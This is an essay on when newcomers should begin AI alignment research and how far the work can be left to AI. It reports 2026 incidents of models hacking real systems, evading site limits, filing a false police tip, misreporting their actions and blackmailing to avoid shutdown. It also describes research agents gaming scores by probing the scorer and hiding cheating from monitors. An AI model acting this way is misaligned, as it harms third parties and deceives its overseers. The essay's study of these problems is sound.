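|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 67% |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 33% |
| 2/3 | 3/4 | 11% |

Nobody has measured these chances. Under almost any forecast, someone who thinks today's best research agendas are nearly as promising as those of 2029 should start now.

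The example also assumes that people who start now never change their minds. In practice they can work on today's agenda for three years and then move to the better one. With *q* at 1/5, that gives them a 65% chance of doing relevant work in time:

1/5 × 1/4 + 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.65

Choosing an agenda now is better than waiting, but only by five percentage points for three years of work. If changing agendas lowered a newcomer's later 75% chance by even seven points, the advantage would disappear. How they would otherwise spend the three years matters more, since they can train before choosing an agenda.

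Some of the information people are waiting for comes from early attempts. Researchers learned that simple probes could match sparse autoencoders only by building the autoencoders and running the comparison. Suppose half of the improvement from 1/4 to 3/4 comes from watching AI develop, and the other half from trying out alignment ideas. If everyone waits, an agenda chosen in three years will have only a 1/2 chance of being relevant, and the threshold for *q* drops from two thirds to a half.

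If one person waits, others will carry on, but the person waiting contributes nothing to what they learn. Suppose 100 researchers make the early attempts and 100 people choose agendas afterwards. On average, each attempt raises each later person's chance of choosing a relevant agenda by a quarter of a percentage point. This adds up to 25 points, as much as the 25% chance that the attempt was itself relevant. The average overstates the value of later attempts, because the hundredth person to test an idea usually learns less than the first. Still, a newcomer who runs an informative test and publishes the result, even a negative one, may do more good by improving other people's choices than through the project's own chance of success.

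### Sudden progress and long lead times

Hanson's critics mostly accept that there will be more to do later. Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview* (2019) argues that there is also plenty to do now, and lists open problems that more AI progress would not make much easier. One is how to define following norms, or having a limited impact on the world, precisely enough that someone could design an AI to meet the definition.

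Byrnes also thinks progress could be sudden. In 2002 Grigori Perelman announced a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in geometry that had been open for a century. The proof built on ideas from the 1980s, but nobody knew how close those ideas had come until it appeared. AI could make a similar jump if a new version of a system could make full use of existing resources, such as the world's books and computers, when the previous version could not. Byrnes replied that the citation statistics only show academics working on many different problems, which is compatible with an occasional surprise.

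So far, events have fit Hanson's view better. Developers have released successive models, each somewhat better than the last, and several companies have stayed close together. But gradual progress can be fast, and a smooth curve gives people little warning if they misjudge its steepness, as most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison did.

Even a gradual approach could end badly if the research takes longer than the warning allows. Researchers who can reproduce a failure know what to study, but not necessarily how to fix it. Byrnes describes a case where AGI takes *N* years and the safety research takes *N* + 5. He imagines a decade or two of worsening accidents. After each one, people propose fixes that don't work, or that work but make the AI less useful, while developers keep building more powerful systems.

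People also need time to train. Hanson's own rule was to build a field when the time it takes is close to the time remaining. If a newcomer needs three years to become useful and another three to finish a serious project, they would finish around the end of 2032 if they started now, or around the end of 2035 if they waited three years. Waiting would leave very little time before 2038 for anyone to build on the work or for a company to adopt it.

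Some choices may also become harder to reverse. Today's AI research partly determines what kind of AGI people build, and Byrnes thinks it is far easier to steer away from a dangerous design decades early than after somebody has posted working code online. Hanson said he was looking for this sort of special reason for early work. It supports having a few people compare designs and warn about the bad ones, but doesn't obviously call for a large field.

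### What early researchers should do if progress is gradual

Buck Shlegeris's *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk* (2022) is probably the most useful answer to Hanson for someone choosing a topic. ("Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from modest to transformative abilities, and "x-risk" means existential risk.) If takeoff is fast, the danger will never look much more obvious than it does now, so the people who already worry about catastrophe will do most of the alignment research and should simply try to solve the problem.

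If takeoff is slow, many alignment problems will appear first in weaker systems that companies want to sell, and companies will put many people to work on them. Early researchers should try to predict which parts of the problem this later, larger workforce will neglect, and work on those. One example of work that companies will pay for anyway, from the discussion of the post, is making human feedback more efficient, so that a model learns as much from fewer ratings. But companies may put off finding ways to supervise AI on tasks that people find hard to judge.

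Hanson asked why early work would be especially valuable if AI progress doesn't come in a few large jumps. Shlegeris thinks it is valuable because later researchers will be busy with whatever is visibly going wrong. A newcomer who waits until a problem is obvious may also end up doing work that somebody else would have done, because companies will by then have their own reasons to solve it.

One commenter thought that even slow progress might never make the danger obvious. Companies fix the faults that their customers and raters notice, so after several rounds the remaining faults will tend to be the ones nobody can see. Shlegeris's critics also doubted that commercial fixes would carry over to different kinds of AI, since a developer might make a self-driving car behave well with a thousand small patches that would be no help elsewhere.

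### The warnings of 2026

In 2022, Hanson wrote that no machine-learning system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. The systems of 2026 have not mounted one either, but they have caused many smaller accidents.

On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for testing, and a mistake in an outside firm's test environment then let the models reach the internet. Days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that intentionally gave it internet access. When Anthropic examined its own incidents in September, it found two recurring problems. Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the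 real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

The October report on Claude's behaviour on real websites described milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
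- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a model that Anthropic had told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic published its report nearly twelve weeks later. The company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

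Much like Hanson's car crashes, these accidents were small and varied, and they did little harm. They are also the kind of problem he said people should work on, concrete things going wrong in concrete systems. Part of the apparent increase may come from Anthropic trying to publish such findings more often. But more reports give researchers more cases to study, whether or not the underlying rate has risen.

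A more capable model can be less well aligned than the one before, even at a company that is trying to improve both capability and alignment. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped it, although it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal story *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that Astra was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and that it more often went ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

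*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. This is weaker evidence than a documented incident, because outsiders can't examine the models and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the sources have seen systems that the public hasn't, so a newcomer shouldn't dismiss their concerns.

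Together, these events meet Hanson's condition for working on the faults of today's AI agents. They are weaker evidence about superhuman systems. Claude's worst incidents came from pursuing an assigned task too narrowly, which is very different from planning to take power, and research on the first problem might not help with the second.

### Whether developers can fix failures as they appear

Some researchers look at the same gradual progress and conclude that alignment is easier than they had feared. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, left an AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported in 2026 that Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can fail many times and learn from each mistake, and that no single new model will be able to overpower everyone else, because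 new models are expensive, improve slowly during training and are only somewhat better than the last. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress.

The optimists point to how developers now build AI. In the 2010s, many researchers expected advanced systems to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, where they might never pick up human values. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they begin with some grasp of what people mean by "helpful" or "harmful". Researchers can also create misaligned models on purpose and test which remedies work, as they did in Anthropic's auditing game.

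Developers seem to have corrected some failures, such as blackmail. In experiments in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic traced the behaviour in Claude to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and says it has removed it completely from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. But a year after those experiments, some of the same researchers found four new kinds of failure in leading models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers.

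Correcting failures one model at a time works if somebody notices each failure, the failure does limited damage, and the fix removes the cause instead of hiding the symptom. GPT-6.1 Astra is encouraging on the first two conditions, because OpenAI's tests caught the problem before any customer used the model. The unauthorised intrusions are less encouraging, because they happened during the tests. Interpretability may help with the third condition, as it did when Anthropic used it to check whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 was behaving well partly because it recognised tests.

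Even people who favour this approach expect it to get harder. Jan Leike, who worked on the original RLHF paper and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has been pleasantly surprised by methods that use weaker AI to help supervise stronger AI, but expects many of them to fail once models are far more capable than people. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't achieve it without regulation. Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple had reached their conclusions by January, before the summer's incidents.

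If the optimists are right, a newcomer has less reason to do speculative research, but the field still needs people to find and correct failures. A newcomer gains very little by waiting to start that work. Someone who studies why agents exceed their permissions already has real cases and models to experiment on, so a topic chosen now may be almost as likely to prove relevant as one chosen in three years, as the bottom row of the table shows. A rise in that chance from 1 in 4 to 3 in 4 is easier to believe for research on supervising systems far more capable than any person. A newcomer drawn to that problem could spend the next few years working on today's agents and switch when stronger systems let them test their ideas.

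## The case for leaving the research to future AI

Hanson would leave most alignment research to later researchers who will know more. Some people who expect AI much sooner than he does would leave it to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, told 80,000 Hours in February 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI more in their safety work as it improves. If that works, people may do only a small share of alignment research, and a newcomer's first few years of work will be a tiny part of that share.

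If current trends continue, AI could come to do far more research than people. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that once AI does about as much research as people do, its research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. They accept that this makes some early work pointless. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand today makes a difference only until that happens. A student who runs alignment experiments by hand could be in the same position.

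### When waiting finishes the job sooner

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when someone with a long calculation and a fixed budget should go to the beach before buying a computer. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a trend known as Moore's law. Someone who waits *s* months before buying will finish after:

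finish time = *s* + *T* × 2^(−*s*/*d*)

*T* is the number of months the job would take on today's computer, and *d* is the number of months computer speed takes to double. Each month of waiting delays the start by a month but shortens the calculation. The first month shortens it by roughly *T* × ln 2/*d* months, so waiting helps only if *T* exceeds *d*/ln 2. With *d* = 18, the threshold is about 26 months.

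For a longer job, the best wait is:

best wait = (*d*/ln 2) × ln(*T* × ln 2/*d*)

| Months on today's computer | Best wait | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | none | 24 months |
| 41 | 12 months | 38 months |
| 60 | 22 months | 48 months |
| 120 | 40 months | 66 months |

The computer on sale after 22 months is 2.3 times as fast, so the 60-month job takes only 26 months on it. Someone who waits for it finishes a year before someone who starts at once.

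*Simulations* (2012) repeats the calculation but notes that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If computers stopped improving after the first year, the person who waited 22 months would finish after 59.5 months instead of 60.

AI labour may grow much faster than computing power did. If it grew 25-fold a year, the project length above which waiting gets the work done sooner would fall from 26 months to less than four. A project that would take today's AI systems five years would finish soonest if it started in about ten months, and would then take about four months. But much of this growth would come from running more copies of the same AI, which doesn't speed up steps that must be done in order.

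An early start also makes more sense for research than for a computation, because a researcher can begin without AI and let it take over later. Gottbrath's team assumed that the buyer spends the whole budget on one computer and has to keep it. If someone does the first 22 months of a 60-month project and then passes the rest to AI that works 2.3 times as fast, the project takes about 38 months. Waiting those 22 months and then giving AI the whole project would take over nine months longer.

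Leaving alignment research to future AI differs from an astronomer waiting for a faster computer to run a long calculation. The astronomer knows what to calculate and can usually trust the answer. In alignment, much of the work is finding the right question, and people still have to check the answers at human speed. A faster computer also doesn't bring the astronomer's deadline closer, whereas AI that can speed up alignment research will probably speed up AI development too, leaving less time for the research.

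### Adding to AI's work or multiplying it

How much human research matters depends on how it combines with AI research. The 2025 forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* compares two simple models. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, whether people or AI do it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge what AI does, so the better they understand the problem, the more they get out of each hour of AI work.

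Suppose that by the deadline people have done 3,000 researcher-years of alignment research and AI has done the equivalent of another 30,000 (both numbers are only illustrative). In the additive model the total rises from 3,000 to 33,000, and with logarithmic returns the marginal value of a human year falls by a factor of 11. In the earlier example, where the threshold for success lay somewhere between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, one more human year would raise the chance of success by about 1 in 228,000 instead of 1 in 21,000. The human year adds less because AI has already raised the chance of success from 49% to 84%.

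That assumes the AI work is certain to arrive in time and to be any good. If there is an even chance that it contributes nothing, the human year keeps more than half its value:

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/11 = 0.55

Even if the chance that AI contributes nothing is only one in ten, a year of human research keeps 18% of its value, twice as much as if AI's help were certain. Someone who accepts the additive model still has a reason to do research now, in case AI doesn't help.

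For the multiplicative model, let *m* stand for how well people direct the research and *L* for the total amount of labour. The effective amount of research is *m* × *L*, and with logarithmic returns:

chance of success = (ln *m* + ln *L* − ln *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

Because *m* and *L* are in separate terms, a 1% improvement in direction adds the same amount however much labour there is, about 0.14 percentage points in this example. But the extra labour needed to match that improvement grows with the total, from 30 researcher-years when the total is 3,000 to 330 when it is 33,000.

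If a year of a newcomer's work improved the field's direction by just one part in 3,000, that year would be worth as much as a year of ordinary research in a field with 3,000 researcher-years and no AI. It is hard to say whether a typical newcomer could manage even that, because many people already argue about what the field should do, and each additional voice probably changes less. Future AI might also choose good directions without help. A newcomer could even make the field's direction worse by persuading it to pursue a bad idea.

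A commenter on the forum post questions whether human expertise will be the main constraint for long. Someone who wants AI to solve a particular problem could study that problem now to prepare to supervise the AI later, as a professor supervises graduate students. Or they could work on scalable oversight, methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge themselves. The commenter favours oversight because it would let companies use more powerful AI at the same level of risk and would help with everyone's problems at once. The response was that nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe well enough to hold it constant, and that learning to measure it would take fundamental research.

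### Which research can wait

The same person's work may fit the additive model on one day and the multiplicative model on the next. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts alignment research into four kinds according to how soon AI will take it over. The forecasts date from March 2026, and the last column shows which model seems to fit each kind better:

| Kind of work | Example | Forecast | Better fit |
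|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a clear specification | Training a sparse autoencoder on a chosen layer | AI does nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months | Additive |
| Open-ended technical work | Working out what a circuit represents | AI may do much of it alone by mid-2027 | Mostly additive |
| Making a vague concern precise | Defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it | AI roughly doubles progress, with no leap within 18 months | Multiplicative |
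| Judging directions | Deciding whether a threat deserves attention | Probably the last to go | Multiplicative |

The first row looks safest. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that AI researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 have already found better fixes for well-specified alignment failures than the one-shot ideas of 28 experienced people. The lower rows are more speculative. Africa knew of hardly any quantitative evidence on how well AI makes vague concerns precise, and thought AI might be able to reproduce what people call research taste (the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing) by searching through possibilities.

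If Africa is right, the value of choosing good directions rises as experiments get cheaper, and funders should stop paying mainly for people who carry them out. This is awkward for newcomers, since many researchers learn to choose their own experiments by carrying out other people's. But the argument also helps newcomers choose between projects. A large engineering project that can be clearly specified is a good candidate for the wait calculation, and a newcomer might do better to write the specification now and let AI build the project next year. Working out what a test of deception should measure is harder to put off, because later experiments will depend on the answer.

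Some safety researchers make a more modest case for experiments on current models. They expect most of the important work to happen in the short period after a company trains the first model that could cause a catastrophe and before it puts that model to use. They consider today's experiments a weak substitute for that work, but think practice and reusable tools might save a few days when researchers' time is most valuable, which could justify months of effort now. Critics reply that a misleading experiment could leave researchers worse prepared than no experiment.

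### Problems that come before the help does

MacAskill and Moorhouse were replying to people who would leave every problem except alignment until after superintelligence arrives. Those people think a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make the other problems irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve them. Alignment is an exception even on this view, because nobody can ask an aligned superintelligence for help until somebody has aligned one.

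*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that many other problems can't wait either. Some will arrive before AI is good enough to deal with them. For example, a small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country, and would then also control any more capable AI that could have undone the damage. Alignment has a similar problem on a smaller scale. In 2026, agents broke into real computer systems before any AI could reliably prevent it.

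In other cases, people will have to act before AI can help. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has been in force for almost 60 years. The United States and China might agree now to share the benefits of superintelligence, because each would rather have 20% of the world's power for certain than a 20% chance of all of it, but once one of them has won, it will have no reason to sign. New institutions can take years to negotiate and people take years to train, even with clever AI advisers.

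Most of these examples concern laws and politics, so they support governance careers at least as much as technical ones. The most relevant point for alignment researchers is that people can bring AI's help forward by collecting good data, writing well-defined questions and building the tools that AI systems need to work on a problem. If AI labour grows 25-fold a year, starting this process three months earlier would give alignment about 2.2 times as much AI labour at every later date. One person's dataset would move the schedule by far less, but it would also multiply the later work.

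### Knowing when to trust an automated researcher

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) proposes a nearer goal than aligning superintelligence, which is to build AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith calls such an AI an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an idea Jan Leike suggested in 2022. Building one can't be harder than aligning superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP. If people could align superintelligence unaided, they could also do it by building AI researchers first, and would probably finish sooner.

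If Carlsmith is right, human researchers may not need to solve the whole alignment problem before the deadline, but they do need to get good research out of AI and be able to tell that it is good. They can't leave all of that to AI, because they would be relying on the systems they were trying to check.

People can assess research by examining the result or by examining how it was produced. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory may still trust it because of its authors' reputations and the reviewers who checked it. Researchers usually have good evidence that their human colleagues are trying to get things right. They have less of that evidence with AI, which might cheat on a test or tell its supervisors what they want to hear, so they have to examine its results more closely.

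Some kinds of research are easier to evaluate than others. Carlsmith thinks the easiest is work whose success can be measured by a single number, such as the rate at which a model flatters its users. Most experimental alignment research is harder to judge, but scientists have a good record with work of this sort because they can test an interpretation by using it to make a new prediction. Conceptual research is harder still. It includes defining agency, identifying threats that don't exist yet and arguing that a system is safe enough to use. People can only think about such work and argue over it, as philosophers do, and they often go on disagreeing. Highly theoretical work can still be empirical if its predictions can be tested, so Carlsmith would count Einstein's relativity as empirical because astronomers could check it.

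Carlsmith would therefore automate empirical alignment research first, then use it to improve the methods for checking everything else. For instance, AI systems could run huge numbers of experiments on interpretability and scalable oversight, and people could use the results to decide how far to trust AI with conceptual questions. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that reaching an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

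The plan could still fail for more ordinary reasons. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent research to train AI on and few experts to judge the results. A company might also build a good automated researcher but give it too little time or computing power. Human research done now would provide more examples, but only if it is worth imitating.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute are less confident that empirical work is safe to automate. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that even if AI doesn't deliberately sabotage the research, its honest mistakes could convince a company that a dangerous system is safe. Even a routine experiment involves judgements about what to test and what the result means. AI trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. It may also make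 mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as putting the word "scheming" in the name of a test file that the model being tested can read.

A collection of sound papers can mislead people too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next AI system isn't scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose a company starts with even odds that the system is scheming, and each paper on its own would halve those odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they all rest on the same assumption and add nothing to one another, it falls only to about 33%. AIs with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, and a company that counted their papers as independent would be far too confident.

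Other sciences correct such errors over time. In the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travelled through an "aether". The field dropped the idea after an 1887 experiment failed to detect it and Einstein published special relativity in 1905. In alignment, however, a company could deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that this creates a dilemma. If people check all the research that AI produces, they will slow the work down, but if they stop checking, they may give AI the power to take over. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on the paper with Bowkis, told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that the leading companies' plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

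Research on how to check AI's research is therefore among the hardest kinds to put off, and newcomers could do some of it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking the notes from a completed project that a model can't have seen in training, asking the model to continue from the middle, and comparing its conclusions with the real ones. They also suggest having one team use AI to hide errors in a set of papers while a second team uses AI to help find them.

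### What unfinished research can offer

Soares's 25-year research projects would miss a deadline in 2038. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025) argues that they may still be worth starting, because AI could finish them. Even a very incomplete agenda gives people something specific to ask future AIs to develop, so they can rely less on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The argument applies most clearly to theoretical work on agency and decision-making. The case for interpretability depends less on it, because interpretability has more uses in the short term.

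Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter, accepted that half a paper on decision theory is better than nothing but thought that short timelines make such work about ten times less useful. It takes time from work on current systems or policy, and if the theory is wrong, AI may build on the mistake. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected that theorists like the argument because it lets them carry on as before. The tenfold figure is a guess, but the objection about wrong theories is serious because, by the reasoning of Bowkis and colleagues, AI might develop a bad theory into something very convincing.

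Somebody also has to choose to give the agenda to AI. Nikola Jurkovic replied to Vladimir_Nesov that AI companies' leaders will decide what their AI researchers work on, so an agenda that those leaders don't respect may never be pursued. Jurkovic therefore advised researchers to build credibility and good relations with the companies, which may also want human experts to supervise large numbers of AI agents. John Wentworth disagreed, because anyone can already use leading models for their own research and could continue to do so if even one company kept selling access. Others answered that companies might keep their best models to themselves, or use so much computing power for their own research that outsiders couldn't keep up.

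A newcomer can prepare for either people or AI to take over the work by writing a research agenda that a stranger could continue. The agenda should state a precise question and explain how to recognise a wrong answer, because the people supervising an AI may know less about the subject than the newcomer does.

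## How well AI systems already do alignment research

Leaving research to future AI makes sense only if AI turns out to be good at it. In 2026, several groups tested this by giving AI agents real research problems. The agents did best on problems where a computer could score every attempt, and much worse on problems where experts had to judge the work.

Anthropic ran the two tests closest to alignment. Both used automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and analyse experiments with little human direction. The agents worked on outcome-gradable problems, where a computer can score progress.

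### Training a strong model with a weak one

Researchers can't yet test how well people would supervise AI more capable than themselves, so they use a small model in place of the human supervisor. In weak-to-strong supervision, this weak model labels a set of examples, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. If the strong model only learns to copy the weak model, it will perform no better. Ideally, it infers the intended task from the labels and outperforms the weak model.

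Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Anthropic's April 2026 study, used a teacher with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

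The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 65% right has a PGR of 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. With the made-up scores above, the student would get 64.6% right at a PGR of 0.23 and 79.4% at 0.97. The agents cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

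Each agent had its own workspace and shared its findings and code with the others. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a PGR each time. One of their methods, which scored 0.93, used an interpretability technique. It searched the strong model's activations for a direction that seemed to separate true from false, then gave more weight to training examples where that direction agreed with the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues write that the agents succeeded with many approaches the researchers had expected to fail.

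The two people were tuning existing methods, though, while the agents were free to invent new ones and had about seven times as many working hours (if the people worked eight-hour days). At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its next study, the two people's time would have cost about $17,000, which is similar to the cost of the agents. The agents got a far better result, but nobody knows how well the people would have done with the same freedom and as many attempts.

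### How well the April methods transferred

Wen and colleagues tested whether the agents' methods generalised by applying two of them to mathematics and coding tasks, adjusting only the settings. According to Anthropic's own summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. That method relied on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

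Wen and colleagues also tried one of the better ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that their way of getting the model's opinion was too crude, so a better trial might succeed. There is no evidence yet that the April methods improve a commercial model.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics question was usually correct, so it had the student pick that answer and ignore the teacher. On the coding task, where the student had to predict whether a program worked, agents ran the program to find out.

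Some agents extracted correct labels from the scoring system. An agent would change its prediction for one example, leave the others alone, and see whether the PGR went up or down. Because there were only two possible labels, the direction of the change revealed the correct one. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole the agents found others. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very low, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. The agents could submit so often that they were in effect practising on the test, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence that the agents found something real.

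### Ten known faults

Anthropic's second study, in August, was closer to what alignment teams do at AI companies. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to train ten familiar faults out of small open models. The faults included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). The revised paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

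Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours:

1. Four other agents surveyed the published research and wrote up each method in enough detail to reproduce it.
2. Each of the five agents read the survey and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing how well it worked.
3. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
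4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and three tests of general ability, then posted the scores for all the agents to read.

A method's safety score was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't win by exploiting one easy benchmark. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, compared with 60% under an arithmetic mean.

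The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap. Sycophancy was harder. In runs that tested which parts of the system mattered, the full team closed 23% of the gap in one comparison and 29% in another.

For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in most audits where another AI made up new situations to provoke the fault. This test was more thorough than April's, and the agents did better on it. But when the agents tried to improve only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over to others, so the result depended on people having assembled several good benchmarks for each fault.

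The fixes may have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A method failed the check on general ability only if the drop was statistically significant, which took a fall of roughly 11 to 13 points. No single drop is strong evidence, but if the methods did no harm and the ten measurements were independent, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand. The measurements weren't fully independent, since some faults shared a target model, but ten drops out of ten are still a reason for concern.

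### The comparison with 28 researchers

For seven of the ten faults, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the faults and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

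Unlike the people, the agents saw how their ideas performed and could use that to improve them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts per fault, compared with about four human ideas, and some of those 150 will have scored well by luck.

The best human idea and the best agent method for the deception problem both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, and differed mainly in the details. The agents may therefore have won because they had extra attempts to test and refine an approach that the people had also thought of. Such testing is still useful to a company, because an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the cost of the processors it trains on. But the result doesn't show that agents have better ideas than experienced researchers who can run experiments.

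In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This resembles the companies' plan to have each generation of AI help align the next. Sonnet 5 could only create training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version it produced scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered the same ten faults Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Anthropic's full training also has to deal with faults beyond those ten.

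A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent retrained the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In other cases, agents copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. However, the monitor used the same model as the agents and may have missed some cheating.

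### Whether the agents needed human ideas

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether human guidance helps. In April, agents did much better when each started with a different direction. Without directions, all nine soon settled on similar ideas and finished at almost three times the human baseline, but well short of 0.97. In August, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

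But the agents got different kinds of human guidance in the two studies. In April they got vague hints, such as to try interpretability tools or to change how much weight each training example gets, and still had to invent a method. In August they got written proposals that they had to carry out faithfully before trying anything else. Wen and colleagues had also tried giving agents specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance, which is closer to the August setup, and this worked much worse than vague hints. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed, and the agents lost time on them. In August the agents could drop a bad idea after a fair trial, which may be why the human proposals did no harm.

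The problems also differed. The April agents had to find something much better than the published methods they started from, most of which scored around 0.2, so it hurt progress when they all searched in the same place. The August faults had well-known remedies. For example, 98% of the attempts on sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. If the standard approach works, agents lose little by all choosing it. Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of ideas and progress. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it by changing only the type of problem.

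The August study gives stronger evidence on its question than the April study does on its own, because it had 30 runs of each kind across seven faults. The April study compared one team of nine agents with another on a single problem. Agents within a team read each other's findings, so the study was closer to having one run of each kind than nine.

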